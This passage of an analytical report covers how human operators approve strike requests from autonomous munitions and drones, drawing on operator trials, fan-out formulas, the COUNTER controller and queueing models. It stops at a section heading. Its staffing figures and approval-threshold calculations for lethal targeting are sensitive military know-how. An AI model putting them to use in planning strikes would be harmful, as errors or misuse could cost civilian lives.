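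The second operator, B, may also lack context. B might not know what A had checked, or that A had refused a similar vehicle nearby ten minutes earlier. The model doesn't account for this, because it bases the quality of a decision on who makes it and when, but not on who held it before. If B needs more than the one minute to spare in the four-minute window to catch up, the sequence drops from 90.5% to 66.5%.

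A loss of accuracy would do less damage. The sequence would do worse than sending everything to B only if B were right less than 45% of the time on transferred requests. It therefore makes sense to design the handover mainly to save B time, for example by showing B what A has already checked.

The software could also record whether A has opened the request. If A always opens requests promptly when present, the software could move an unopened request to B after 30 seconds. B would then answer just as the two-and-a-half-minute window closed, and if reply times are fixed, the sequence would again give 90.5%. A failed data link could also leave a request unopened, but that is a separate problem.

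## Operator trials with search munitions and Tomahawk missiles

The two-operator example used invented reply times and accuracies, which trials with real people could replace with measurements. The closest trial used the LOCAAS-based test station at the Air Force Research Laboratory, where participants identified targets and sent simulated munitions to attack them. Other researchers designed controls for redirecting the Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight, and used simulated armed drones to study how many vehicles one person can supervise.

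### Four, eight and sixteen munitions

Carretta and colleagues tested 12 men aged 20 to 45, all military or civilian employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Each man sat at a laptop that showed the munitions on a map and had to find the targets, judge their priority, assign munitions to them and authorize the attack.

In manual mode, the operator authorized each strike separately and the munition flew straight to its target. In cooperative mode, he could request a time for the attack. No munition attacked until he had authorized every pairing of munition and target. The software then chose flight paths so that the munitions arrived together. He completed nine trials in each mode with each team size (4, 8 and 16 munitions), 54 in all.

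The number of high-priority targets hit did not differ significantly between the modes. Almost every munition hit a high- or low-priority target. With 16 munitions, the average number of hits was 15.99 in cooperative mode and 15.93 in manual mode. These scores left almost no room for improvement, so automation could still affect accuracy on harder tasks.

The modes differed much more in timing and workload. The table gives averages, and the times are evidently in seconds. Planning time runs from selecting the first target to authorizing the attack, and workload is the score on a NASA questionnaire.

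| Munitions and mode | Planning time | Authorization to last hit | Spread of hits (standard deviation) | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, cooperative | 22.5 | 117.2 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 4, manual | 39.4 | 63.1 | 10.2 | 28.8 |
| 8, cooperative | 36.0 | 124.6 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| 8, manual | 61.3 | 65.6 | 17.6 | 39.0 |
| 16, cooperative | 70.2 | 148.1 | 9.1 | 21.2 |
| 16, manual | 105.2 | 75.0 | 27.4 | 51.2 |

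Planning took 50% to 75% longer in manual mode. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, is the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Calculated from the published test statistics, the effect of control mode was 0.65 on planning time, 0.79 on the spread of hits and 0.74 on workload. Researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large, but these values are high partly because each man used both modes, which removes differences between people from the comparison.

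Carretta and colleagues concluded that operators working manually were less efficient, mainly because their attacks were more spread out and gave an enemy time to respond to the first hit. But manual mode was faster when planning time was added to flight time. It took about 35 seconds less on average from selecting the first target to hitting the last, because no munition waited for the others.

With 16 munitions, cooperative mode took an average of 218 seconds from the first selection to the last hit. Coordinating an attack therefore uses up part of the target window after the operator has decided. Software that holds approved strikes for a joint attack would need to check that the earliest approvals are still valid.

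The planning times come to between four and ten seconds per munition, much less than the 45 seconds per request assumed in the earlier estimates. However, they aren't full decision times, because timing started only when the participant selected his first target and so excluded any time he had already spent studying the images.

The trial also provides very little evidence about mistakes. The 12 men made only two false alarms between them, too few to analyse. A false alarm needs a false target, so the two errors should be compared with the number of false targets on the map, which the published account doesn't give, rather than with the roughly 6,000 assignments it would have taken to assign every munition in every trial.

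### Harder images and a second check

*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) gives a fuller account of the trial. Participants saw still laser-radar images of each target from the top, side, front and back. These were easier to judge than a single picture from a passing munition would be. A poster beside the laptop also showed participants what the possible targets looked like.

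The same report includes an experiment in which 16 people watched either one or four videos at a time from very small drones. Targets stayed on screen for an average of 2.6 seconds, and the participants found 72% of them. They were more likely to find targets that stayed in view longer, but size on the screen made no detectable difference. Thirteen of the 98 targets were found by everyone, and one was found by nobody.

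Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 4.3 out of 5, even though they missed more than a quarter of the targets. In the munitions trial, where they hit nearly every target, the average was 4.75. People can't take account of targets they never noticed, so an operator's confidence is a poor guide to performance.

False alarms increased with four videos on a small display. Carretta and colleagues suggested adding a step in which the operator or someone else reviews a snapshot or short clip of each suspected target, which is close to an authorization request. They warned that this review could delay reports considerably and cause more missed targets, because confirming one detection takes attention away from finding the next.

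That is a good reason to separate searching from approving. In a munition team the software does most of the searching, so operators avoid much of this problem if they only judge requests, but not if they must also watch the map, redirect munitions and answer messages.

### Redirecting Tomahawks in flight

The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile. Like LOCAAS, it originally needed no operator after launch. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* describes how an upgrade that let commanders redirect the missile in flight created a need for a system of human control. Designers usually begin by studying people who already do a job, but nobody had done this job before.

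When an urgent target appears, the operator has to find a missile that can reach it in time, and may have to give up that missile's original target. Cummings describes an interface with two displays. One shows the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for comparing launch times, impact times and remaining fuel. The other supports the retargeting decision and handles messages. A similar time bar for authorization requests could show how much time is left in each target window, which a list in order of arrival would not show.

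Cummings and Guerlain planned the automation with a "decision ladder", a diagram of the steps in a decision and what the operator knows after each one. They considered it just as important to identify where automation should not be used. Software can do many of the calculations for retargeting, such as which missiles have enough fuel. Approving a strike also requires the operator to judge what the object is, which means checking the software's calculation.

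The same two researchers published a study of operator capacity in 2007. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite it as one of several studies in which performance became significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. They also cite it among simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft could do alone. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a review that draws on air traffic control and drone piloting, gives a limit of 16 craft for simple tasks.

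The number of vehicles matters less than how often each one needs help and for how long. The 70% utilization limit is therefore more useful for planning a munition team than a limit of 12 or 16 vehicles. If each request takes 45 seconds, an operator reaches 70% utilization at 56 requests an hour.

The earlier staffing estimates assumed that operators could work without a pause. If each operator is busy no more than 70% of the time, the number needed for 200 munitions rises from 16 to 23, or from seven to ten if two independent looks must agree before each request.

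These figures assume that the 70% limit applies to judging strike requests, which is uncertain. In the studies behind the limit, operators supervised vehicles, a task in which an overloaded operator can miss something on the screen. An overloaded operator with a list of requests may instead judge each one less carefully. Workload can also change how quickly operators decide, so the 45-second decision time may not stay constant as the list grows.

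### Three kinds of waiting

Utilization can also be low while vehicles are waiting for help, because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem is recorded as idle even if an aircraft is circling its target without an order to fire.

Cummings and Mitchell measured this in a simulation in which each of 12 participants supervised four drones attacking air defences. Nine of the participants were active-duty officers or members of an officer training programme. Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and the other with 13. The researchers divided the drones' waiting time into three kinds.

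| Kind of waiting | What is happening | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The operator is working out what this aircraft should do and instructing it | 81.5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |
| Queue | The operator is busy with another aircraft | 35.0 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| Lost awareness | The operator is inactive and has not realized that the aircraft needs attention | 263.7 seconds | 239.7 seconds |

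Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Typically, an operator forgot to arm and fire at a target, or let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it. These lapses varied greatly in length, as the large standard deviations show.

The researchers then put the waits into a formula for "fan-out" (FO), the number of vehicles that one person can control effectively. The original version has only two inputs:

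FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a drone can run alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can help ten others before returning to it, and so can manage 11 drones in all.

The revised version adds the time spent waiting in a queue or because of lost awareness (WT). Interaction waits are already part of IT.

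FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An example shows how much this can matter. It uses an invented neglect time of ten minutes, and the other times are averages from the experiment.

| Waiting before each interaction | Estimated capacity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 vehicles | – |
| 35 seconds in the queue every time | 6.2 vehicles | 26% |
| 264 seconds of lost awareness one time in four | 5.1 vehicles | 39% |
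| Both kinds every time | 2.6 vehicles | 69% |

Using their own data from the busier session, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits lowered estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% reduction came from a mode in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Even in this mode, operators failed to notice some problems.

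The formula has a weakness when waiting comes from a queue. It counts an aircraft's wait as extra operator time, even though the operator is already spending that time helping another aircraft. It makes more sense as a penalty for delay than as an account of how an operator's time is used. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

The waits were also measured with people supervising four aircraft, and would probably have been longer with eight. The simulation compressed a strike lasting several hours into 30 minutes, which may have made problems accumulate faster than they would on a real mission. Only three people used each version of the software, so one unusually distracted participant could have changed a group's results considerably.

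The breakdown of waiting time is more useful for strike requests than the capacity estimates. Interaction waiting corresponds roughly to decision time, and queue waiting to the time a request spends on the list. Clearer images and extra operators can shorten both, but they do little when an operator hasn't noticed a new request. Lost awareness caused by far the longest waits in the experiment.

A sound or a flashing marker can alert an operator to a request, but a drone drifting off course gives no such signal. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a more elaborate method, based partly on the fan-out research. The method used eye tracking to predict when an operator was about to let a drone take damage in a hazardous area, and then alerted the operator. The alerts halved the rate of damage. Routing software could use similar information to move requests that an operator hasn't looked at,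 without moving any that the operator is already judging.

### Relying too much on the software

More help from the software didn't always make things better. Cummings and Mitchell tested four versions of the drone controls:

- The manual version listed each aircraft's schedule in a table.
- The passive version showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- The active version added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes, such as moving a strike to a different time.
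- The superactive version had the timeline and the automatic firing with a 30-second veto, but no recommendations.

In the busier session, people using the active version left aircraft waiting in the queue significantly longer than those using the superactive version, and about as long as those with only a table. The active version's users fixated on following recommendations to improve the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Each recommendation removed one conflict but could create another, so there was often something left to fix. The researchers concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

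Cummings and Mitchell also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough checking. The fixation in their experiment is a related but different problem, in which operators spent too much time on the software's advice. The experiment didn't measure how often people accepted a wrong recommendation to strike.

Every authorization request contains a recommendation, because the software has already classified the object as a target. An operator who accepts that classification without checking it repeats any mistake in it, and the request uses up part of the target window without any benefit.

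The 16 munitions in the earlier estimate would send about 36 requests to strike false targets in half an hour. An operator who judged every request and was right 95% of the time would approve about two of them. An operator who approved a quarter of the requests without checking and judged the rest equally well would approve about ten, five times as many.

Operators might soon distrust software that was wrong so often. Automation bias is probably more dangerous when the software is usually right, because checking then seems like a waste of time. Better recognition software would send fewer requests to strike false targets, but an operator might be more likely to approve each one.

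Designers may be able to reduce the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends a consistent design philosophy that accounts for human limitations, with clear explanations for existing users when an upgrade departs from it. This supports improving displays, but also suggests that training can't make up for a bad one.

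The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) published a first-hand account that is more sceptical about what people can do. Its writer had worked with the Patriot air and missile defence system for more than 35 years. He argues that the role left to people in an automated weapon system can be difficult both to prepare for and to perform, and that the lessons of older systems still apply as technology improves.

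Displays seem the more promising place to start. For example, the software could show an operator the image first and reveal its own classification only after the operator has answered. This would make the software's answer harder to copy, although operators could still guess most of it from receiving a request at all. Mixing in a few test requests with known false targets would make that guess less reliable and show which operators had stopped checking, but each test takes time that a real request might need.

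The Air Force's munitions researchers were working on a different remedy, a control system meant to reduce operator errors when the automation is unreliable. Berg-Yuen, Mehta and colleagues (2012) reported progress on it in *Control of human-machine interaction for wide area search munitions*. The system would assess the operator's workload in real time and compensate for uncertainty in the automation.

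### Judging requests under a backlog

None of these trials measured how accurately people approve or refuse strikes as a list of requests grows. In the munitions trial, participants worked through a set of targets with good images and made too few errors to analyse. Cummings and Mitchell's participants could approve or veto strikes, but the published results cover how long the aircraft waited, not whether the decisions were right.

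With a backlog of requests, some operators might approve strikes after a glance, which would increase strikes on false targets. Others might refuse any request that wasn't immediately clear, which would keep false approvals low but cause them to miss launchers. A single accuracy score would not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

To find out, researchers could give the same operators requests at two rates, one slow enough to prevent a backlog and the other fast enough to create one. For each request, they would need to know the right answer and record how long it waited, how long the operator spent on it and whether it lapsed. They would have to count lapses separately, because operators who let the hardest requests lapse would otherwise seem more accurate than they were.

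Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% would take roughly 430 answered requests at each rate, assuming the answers were independent. With 12 participants, that is 36 requests each, or 27 minutes of judging at 45 seconds a request. Measuring false approvals with the same precision would take about 430 false targets at each rate, so a trial with equal numbers of real and false targets would take twice as long.

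## The COUNTER programme: planning around a slow and fallible operator

Designers can write software that allows for slow and mistaken answers even without good measurements of how operators perform under a backlog. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) did this in Cooperative Operations in Urban Terrain (COUNTER), in which small aircraft sent video of suspicious objects to one operator on the ground. COUNTER was a reconnaissance programme, so an answer could lead at most to a second look at an object, not to a strike.

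### One operator and five aircraft

Baker, Girard and colleagues outline the scheme in *Operator Aided Decision Processes for UAVs in a Stochastic Environment* (2008) and give the details in a chapter of *Optimization and Cooperative Control Strategies* (2009), edited by Hirsch, Commander and colleagues. One aircraft circled at 1,000 to 1,500 feet while the operator picked out objects of interest from its video. Software then gave each of four much smaller aircraft a tour of these objects. The smaller aircraft flew at 50 to 150 feet, low enough to see into vehicles and under camouflage nets.

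The operator had to say whether a particular feature was visible, such as a large gun mounted in the back of a truck, rather than whether the object was a target. The researchers assumed that only targets had this feature. A gun might be visible from behind the truck but hidden from the front, so a second pass could be useful even if the operator made no mistake on the first.

The researchers expected that one person couldn't study the video and also manage four tours, so they gave the choice of second looks to a software controller. Pachter, Chandler and Swaroop developed the first version in *Optimal Control of an ATR Module* (2008), for aircraft with their own target recognition software. The real aircraft didn't carry that software, so Baker and colleagues removed it from the model and relied on the operator alone.

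### When a late answer is worth too little

Each aircraft sets aside some fuel for second looks. The controller's "state", meaning what it keeps track of from one object to the next, is the amount of this reserve that remains. It handles each object in the same way:

1. The aircraft flies over the object, sends video to the operator and continues its tour.
2. After a delay, the operator answers yes or no.
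3. The controller estimates the reward for a second look, given that answer.
4. It estimates the fuel needed to go back, which rises with the delay.
5. It looks up the highest fuel cost worth paying, given the reserve and the number of objects left. If going back costs less than that, the aircraft turns around.

The limits in step 5 come from dynamic programming, a method that solves a series of decisions by starting with the last one and working backwards. The aircraft should turn around if:

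R + V(c − k) > V(c)

Here R is the expected reward for the second look, c is the reserve and k is the fuel needed to go back. V is the reward the aircraft can expect from later objects with a given reserve. A second look is worthwhile only if its expected reward exceeds the reward expected from using the same fuel later.

Pachter, Darbha and Chandler, in *Sequential Inspection Using Loitering*, point out that an aircraft that flies on needs at least twice the operator's delay to get back to the object and make up the lost time. An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a cut-off. Suppose all delays up to 200 seconds are equally likely, the aircraft has 200 seconds of reserve fuel, and one object remains after this one. If the aircraft keeps its whole reserve, it has a 50% chance of being able to return to the last object. Returning to the present object after a 50-second delay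 uses 100 seconds of fuel and cuts that chance to 25%.

If a second look at this object is worth a quarter as much as one at the last object, the aircraft should go back only if the delay is shorter than 50 seconds. After a 60-second delay it should fly on, even though it has enough fuel to go back. With two objects still to come, the cut-off falls to about 32 seconds because there are more uses for the fuel.

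### How long to wait for an answer

An aircraft can avoid the trip back by circling near the object until the operator answers, but then it spends fuel even if no answer comes. Pachter and colleagues worked out how long it should wait. In their basic model, the aircraft scores one point if the answer arrives within its maximum wait, u, and then makes its second look at no further cost. Otherwise it scores nothing and moves on. The best total from object i onwards, with reserve c, is:

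V_i(c) = max over u of { ∫ [1 + V_{i+1}(c − τ)] f(τ) dτ + p(u) V_{i+1}(c − u) }, with the integral from τ = 0 to u

- τ is the operator's delay, and f(τ) describes how likely each delay is.
- p(u) is the chance that the answer takes longer than u.
- The integral covers answers that arrive in time, and the last term covers leaving without one.

At the last object the aircraft can wait until its fuel reserve runs out, since it has no other use for it. The calculation starts there and works back to the first object. The aircraft carries the results as a table, so it doesn't have to do the calculation in flight.

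Pachter and colleagues ran the model with 20 objects, a reserve of 1,000 seconds and delays spread evenly between 1 and 200 seconds. The expected number of second looks rose with the reserve and with the number of objects. They also report that when the reserve was below 200 seconds, the best maximum wait was shorter when more objects remained.

That last result doesn't follow from their formula. Suppose an answer is equally likely to take one minute or two, and the aircraft has two minutes of fuel and two objects to visit. Giving up after one minute at each object gets an average of one answer. Staying at the first object until the answer comes gets an average of 1.25, because half the time the answer takes only one minute and leaves a minute for the other object. With evenly spread delays, each second of silence makes an answer in the next second more likely, so an aircraft that leaves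 early wastes the time it has already spent waiting. The researchers' version of the formula for computing has a minimum where the original has a maximum. This may be only a misprint, or it may explain the discrepancy.

The formula also fits well with their finding that performance suffered when the designers underestimated the longest possible delay, but hardly changed when they overestimated it. With the numbers above, an aircraft that always waited would get nine or ten answers before its reserve ran out. One that gave up after 100 seconds, because its designers assumed no answer took longer, would get six or seven.

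Giving up early makes sense when a long silence suggests that no answer is coming. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, the longest waits occurred when operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. If half of all answers arrive within a minute and the rest take ten, the aircraft should usually leave after the first minute. Pachter and colleagues found that the exact pattern of delays made little difference, but they tried only a few variations, and a split like this could matter a lot.

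Their model also draws each delay independently, but when four aircraft share one operator, a slow answer to one can delay the answers to the others, which is a queueing problem. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming and Operator Models for UAV Operations* (Girard, 2007) lists balancing the load across several operators as a possible extension.

### The operator's error table

The loitering model gives a point for any answer, right or wrong. Baker and colleagues accounted for the operator's mistakes. In their table, D is the chance of detecting a visible feature and F is the chance of reporting one that isn't visible.

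| What the aircraft flew over | Operator answers yes | Operator answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Target with the feature visible | D | 1 − D |
| Target with the feature hidden | F | 1 − F |
| Object that isn't a target | F | 1 − F |

In the middle row, a yes counts as a false alarm even though the object is a target, because the operator had no visual evidence for it. The same standard is right for a strike, because an operator who approves one on a real launcher after seeing only a shadow is correct only by luck.

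The measured error rates are in a report restricted to the US defence department and its contractors, so the chapter leaves D and F as symbols. The researchers suggest that a heavier workload would lower D and raise F.

The chapter assumes that one object in 20 is a target. If D is 90%, F is 10% and the feature is visible from a third of all directions, then out of 1,000 objects the operator would say yes to about 18 of the 50 targets and 95 of the 950 other objects. The chance that an object is a target is therefore only 16% after a single yes, compared with 3.6% after a no.

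In COUNTER's model, the aircraft always came back from the opposite direction, and the feature could be visible on at most one pass. The table compares this with a second pass from the same direction.

| Operator's two answers | Chance of a target, second pass from the opposite direction | Chance of a target, second pass from the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, then yes | 25% | 59% |
| Yes, then no | 15% | 5% |
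| No, then yes | 15% | 5% |
| No, then no | 2.1% | 3.4% |

If the operator answers no, a second look from the opposite direction is better, since it may reveal something that was hidden. If the operator answers yes, a second look from the same direction is much more informative, because the operator can check whether the feature is really there. It would therefore make sense to choose the direction after the operator answers. The 59% figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats the two looks as independent, as Dunkel's simulation did.

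### Choosing a reward for the second look

To decide whether to go back, the controller needs a number for what the second look is worth. Baker and colleagues compared three ways of setting it:

- A certainty measure compared log(o + 1/o) before and after the second look, where o is the odds that the object is a target. It gave more reward the further the odds moved from even.
- Mutual information, a standard quantity in information theory, measured how much the answers revealed about whether the object was a target.
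- For hand-picked values, the researchers assigned a reward to each combination of answers and visibility, with the most for being right on both passes.

The certainty measure gives a negative reward when a new observation brings the odds closer to even, although the object may now deserve more attention. This happens in the example, where a second yes from the opposite direction raises the chance of a target from 16% to 25%.

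The researchers also tested a simple benchmark that sent an aircraft back whenever the operator answered faster than a fixed limit, set slightly above the average delay. They ran each method 100 times, with four aircraft, 20 objects and 1,200 simulated seconds per run. A second look at a target earned a point if the operator said yes on one pass and no on the other, which is correct when the feature is visible on only one of them. A second look at any other object earned a point if both answers were no.

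They then weighted the points because targets are rare. Their weights correspond to one target in 10 objects, but the chapter gives one in 20, so the table shows both.

| Method | Points per run, targets | Points per run, other objects | Weighted total, 1 in 10 | Weighted total, 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay limit only | 0.19 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Certainty measure | 0.61 | 0.07 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
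| Mutual information | 0.50 | 2.08 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Hand-picked values | 0.76 | 0.52 | 8.2 | 15.7 |

The hand-picked values come first under either weighting, but their lead over mutual information is small enough that it could be due to chance. The poor result for the delay limit is clearer. The delay in the operator's answer matters, but a controller that uses only the delay leaves out the answer itself and the remaining fuel.

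The scoring did not penalise wrong answers or wasted fuel, so a method that sent aircraft back more often had more chances to score. The certainty measure almost always sent the aircraft back after a yes, while mutual information mostly did so after a no.

### Flight tests

AFRL (2006) described tests in Indiana in which the programme's aircraft made three flights over two days. The flights confirmed that the aircraft and the control station could exchange video and commands, although bad weather limited some of the tests. AFRL (2007) reported that the aircraft flew more than 40 reconnaissance sorties during Talisman Saber, a joint US and Australian exercise.

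The controller was first tested in flight by March 2008. In *Cooperative Operations in Urban Terrain Program Reaches Important Flight Test Milestone*, Jordan (2008) reports that one operator sent three small aircraft to inspect possible threats hidden in a training site at a Marine Corps base. Sensor operators from AC-130 gunships also controlled and evaluated the video. Jordan calls the tests successful but gives no error rates, delays or number of second looks. A month later, Baker and colleagues still listed measuring the controller's performance in flight as future work, so the evidence that it chooses well comes from simulation.

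### From a second look to a strike

The fuel calculation applies almost unchanged to strike requests, with V(c) as the value of the targets that a munition could still find. Moving on when no answer comes is also a safe default for a strike, because the request then lapses.

COUNTER's model needs an addition to account for ageing evidence, because its objects never moved. A late answer used extra fuel, but the object was still there when the aircraft returned. In the earlier example with one object left, the cut-off was 50 seconds. If the object is a vehicle, and the chance that it is still there falls steadily to zero over the 200 seconds after the first pass, the cut-off drops to about 33 seconds.

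Operator error matters more for strikes and changes the value of a second look. Suppose hitting a real target does as much good as hitting a false one does harm, so a strike needs a better than even chance of a target. After the first yes in the example, a second pass from the opposite direction has no value, because even another yes brings the chance to only 25%. Another yes on a pass from the same direction could raise it to 59%, and that pass is worth about 0.04 of a successful strike. If a false strike does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, neither pass could justify a strike, and the request should be refused unless better evidence is available.

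COUNTER's rewards contain nothing like this threshold, because its mistakes were recoverable. An operator who wrongly reported a gun might waste some of an aircraft's fuel, but somebody could look at the truck again the next day. A later pass cannot correct a mistaken strike. A designer who adapted the controller would have to add a separate, much larger penalty for false approvals, and somebody would have to set its size.

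Permission to strike also differs from the answer "I can see the gun", which only reports what an image shows. Permission includes a judgement about who is standing near the truck and whether an attack is lawful, and the person who gives it may have to answer for the result. Software can reasonably order a second look by itself, since a wrong choice wastes only fuel and time. But if it treated two sightings of a gun as permission to strike, it would be making a decision that nobody had asked the operator to make.

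## Queueing models of an operator's attention

COUNTER's loitering model left out the queue that can form when several aircraft share one operator. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of how many requests will lapse because of this queue.

### How many requests lapse

A simple model needs three rates:

- λ (lambda) is the number of new requests per minute. They arrive at random and independently of one another.
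- μ (mu) is the number of requests the operator could answer per minute without a pause. A mean decision time of 30 seconds gives μ = 2.
- θ (theta) is the rate at which each waiting request lapses. A mean target window of two minutes gives θ = 0.5.

Decision times and target windows vary randomly, and a request that has already waited a minute is no more likely to lapse in the next minute than a new one.

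Let p0 be the chance that the operator is idle. The operator is busy for the rest of the time, 1 − p0, and so answers μ(1 − p0) requests per minute. Since λ requests arrive per minute and all the unanswered ones lapse:

lapse share = 1 − μ(1 − p0)/λ

To find p0, count the requests in the system, including the one the operator has open. Over a long period, this number must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back. It rises at rate λ. It falls at rate μ + (n − 1)θ, because the operator may finish the open request or any of the n − 1 waiting requests may lapse. The chance of having n requests in the system is therefore:

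p(n) = p(n − 1) × λ / [μ + (n − 1)θ]

All these chances must add up to one, which gives:

p0 = 1 / [1 + λ/μ + λ²/(μ(μ + θ)) + λ³/(μ(μ + θ)(μ + 2θ)) + …]

At one request a minute, the sum in the brackets is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.067 + 0.019 + …, or about 1.79. So p0 is about 0.56, the operator is busy 44% of the time, and about 12% of requests lapse. The table gives this case and three others, all with a mean target window of two minutes.

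| Requests per minute | Mean decision time | Operator busy | Requests that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 44% | 12% |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 74% | 26% |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 97% | 51% |
| 1 | 60 seconds | 69% | 31% |

In the first row, the operator is idle more than half the time and still loses about one request in eight, because random arrivals bunch together. An operator who took 30 seconds per decision and was busy 70% of the time, the limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite, would lose about 23% of requests. Staying under that limit doesn't guarantee that requests get answered in time.

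Sixteen munitions on Dunkel's worst battlefield would send up to 50 requests in half an hour. If one operator averaged 45 seconds per request, about 36% would lapse.

A second operator helps a lot, especially if the two share a list. If two requests arrived each minute and each took 30 seconds to handle, two operators with separate lists would lose 12% of requests. Two who shared a list would lose 5%, because neither would sit idle while a request waited for the other. Lee and colleagues found no such benefit from sharing among pairs of people operating robots, so the actual loss would probably be higher than 5%.

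The results depend more on the assumptions when the load is light. If every window lasted exactly two minutes, then at one request a minute 3.5% of requests would lapse instead of 12%. At four requests a minute, 50% would still lapse, because the operator can't answer more than half of them no matter how long the windows last.

A more worrying assumption is that the target stays put once the operator has opened the request. If windows can also close while the operator is judging, the share of requests that lapse at one request a minute rises from 12% to 26%. Convoys would increase that share further.

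### Merging duplicate reports

If two munitions report every target, merging each pair of requests cuts the flow from two requests a minute to one, and the share of requests that lapse from 26% to 12%.

That comparison counts lapsed requests, but the number of targets lost matters more. Without merging, a target with two requests is lost only if both lapse. If the requests lapsed independently, this would happen 7% of the time, compared with 12% with merging. They aren't independent, because both may join the same long list, and both lapse if the vehicle drives off. The true figure without merging is between 7% and 26%, so merging could reduce the number of targets lost or increase it slightly.

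The stronger reasons for merging requests are that it cuts the operator's busy time from 74% to 44% and prevents two operators from giving opposite answers about one vehicle. The software can also add the newer image to the existing request. If this doubled the mean window to four minutes, lapses would fall from 12% to 8%.

Merging two requests by mistake is worse than leaving duplicates unmerged. If the software treats two launchers parked close together as one, the operator may never see a request for the second.

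Updates also take up the operator's attention. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) models an operator who tracks a moving target and tends to drop tasks when requests have been frequent. In every simulated case, the best rule for sending information used a threshold. For a merged request, this suggests sending an update only if it changes something that matters to the decision.

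### Which request comes first

In the simple model, the order of the list does not affect how many requests lapse, because each request takes the same average time to judge and is equally likely to lapse. Order starts to matter when the software can tell requests apart.

Here is an invented list of four requests, in order of arrival:

| Request | Time to judge | Window left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
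| Launcher half hidden by trees | 60 seconds | 135 seconds | 3 |
| Radar in the open | 40 seconds | 145 seconds | 2 |
| Supply truck | 30 seconds | 140 seconds | 1 |
| Launcher on a road | 20 seconds | 130 seconds | 3 |

The operator needs 150 seconds to judge all four requests, which is longer than any of the windows, so at least one request must lapse. A different request lapses under each ordering rule.

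| Rule | Request that lapses | Targets it tends to leave waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Launcher on a road | Recent arrivals, even if they are easy to judge and about to leave |
| Shortest first | Launcher half hidden by trees | Targets that are hard to judge |
| Most urgent first | Radar in the open | Targets with long windows, until those have nearly run out too |
| Highest value first | Supply truck | Targets that the software rates as unimportant |

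Serving the highest-value request first looks best here, but the value depends on the software's classification, which the operator is supposed to check. A fuel truck that the software mistakes for a launcher would go to the front of the queue. The rule also ignores decision time, so the operator could spend two minutes judging a launcher worth three points and miss four radars worth two points each that take 30 seconds apiece.

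Yao and Zhang, engineers at Georgia Tech, write that widely used real-time scheduling rules can maximize the number of tasks scheduled before their deadlines, but weren't designed for the best control performance. Answering the most urgent request first meets every deadline in a waiting list if any order can, but when there isn't enough time for every request, it can miss more deadlines than another order would. Suppose one request needs 60 seconds and has 65 left, while three others need 20 seconds each and have 70 left. Taking the most urgent first answers only the 60-second request in time, while taking the shortest first answers the other three.

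A designer could therefore put the most urgent requests first while the list is short, and rank requests by value per second of decision time when the list gets too long. Under either rule, the software should withdraw requests that the operator no longer has time to judge.

### People who are told what to do next

Simulations tend to favour serving the shortest job first. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that, under a variant of this rule, robots waiting for one person had less downtime than under comparable rules, and a simulated team surveyed an area much faster than under first come, first served.

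Real operators gained less. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, gives fuller results for the two rescue-robot experiments that Sycara and Lewis summarized. The experiments tested the "attention scheduling hypothesis", that software can direct people's attention without making them less efficient. In the second experiment, 30 people each supervised eight robots under all three displays. If the hypothesis were true, shortest first should have produced the most repairs.

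| Average result | Open queue | First come, first served | Shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failures repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Operators who could choose from the open queue repaired at least as many robots as those who followed the theoretically best order. The number of victims found didn't differ significantly between the displays.

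In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, since shortest first was never the worst display. In a later joint analysis of both experiments, the researchers concluded that the experiments had failed to confirm the hypothesis. Both conclusions fit the results, which support shortest first over first come, first served, but give little reason to take the choice away from the operator.

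The joint analysis suggests that people lose time when they can't choose which robot to switch to, because they have to work out a new situation at each switch. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis and colleagues add that good guidance can fail because people have trouble following it as presented. However, operators found the open queue, which lets them choose, more frustrating. For strike requests, a reasonable compromise would be to show the top three and let the operator pick.

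### An operator whose speed changes

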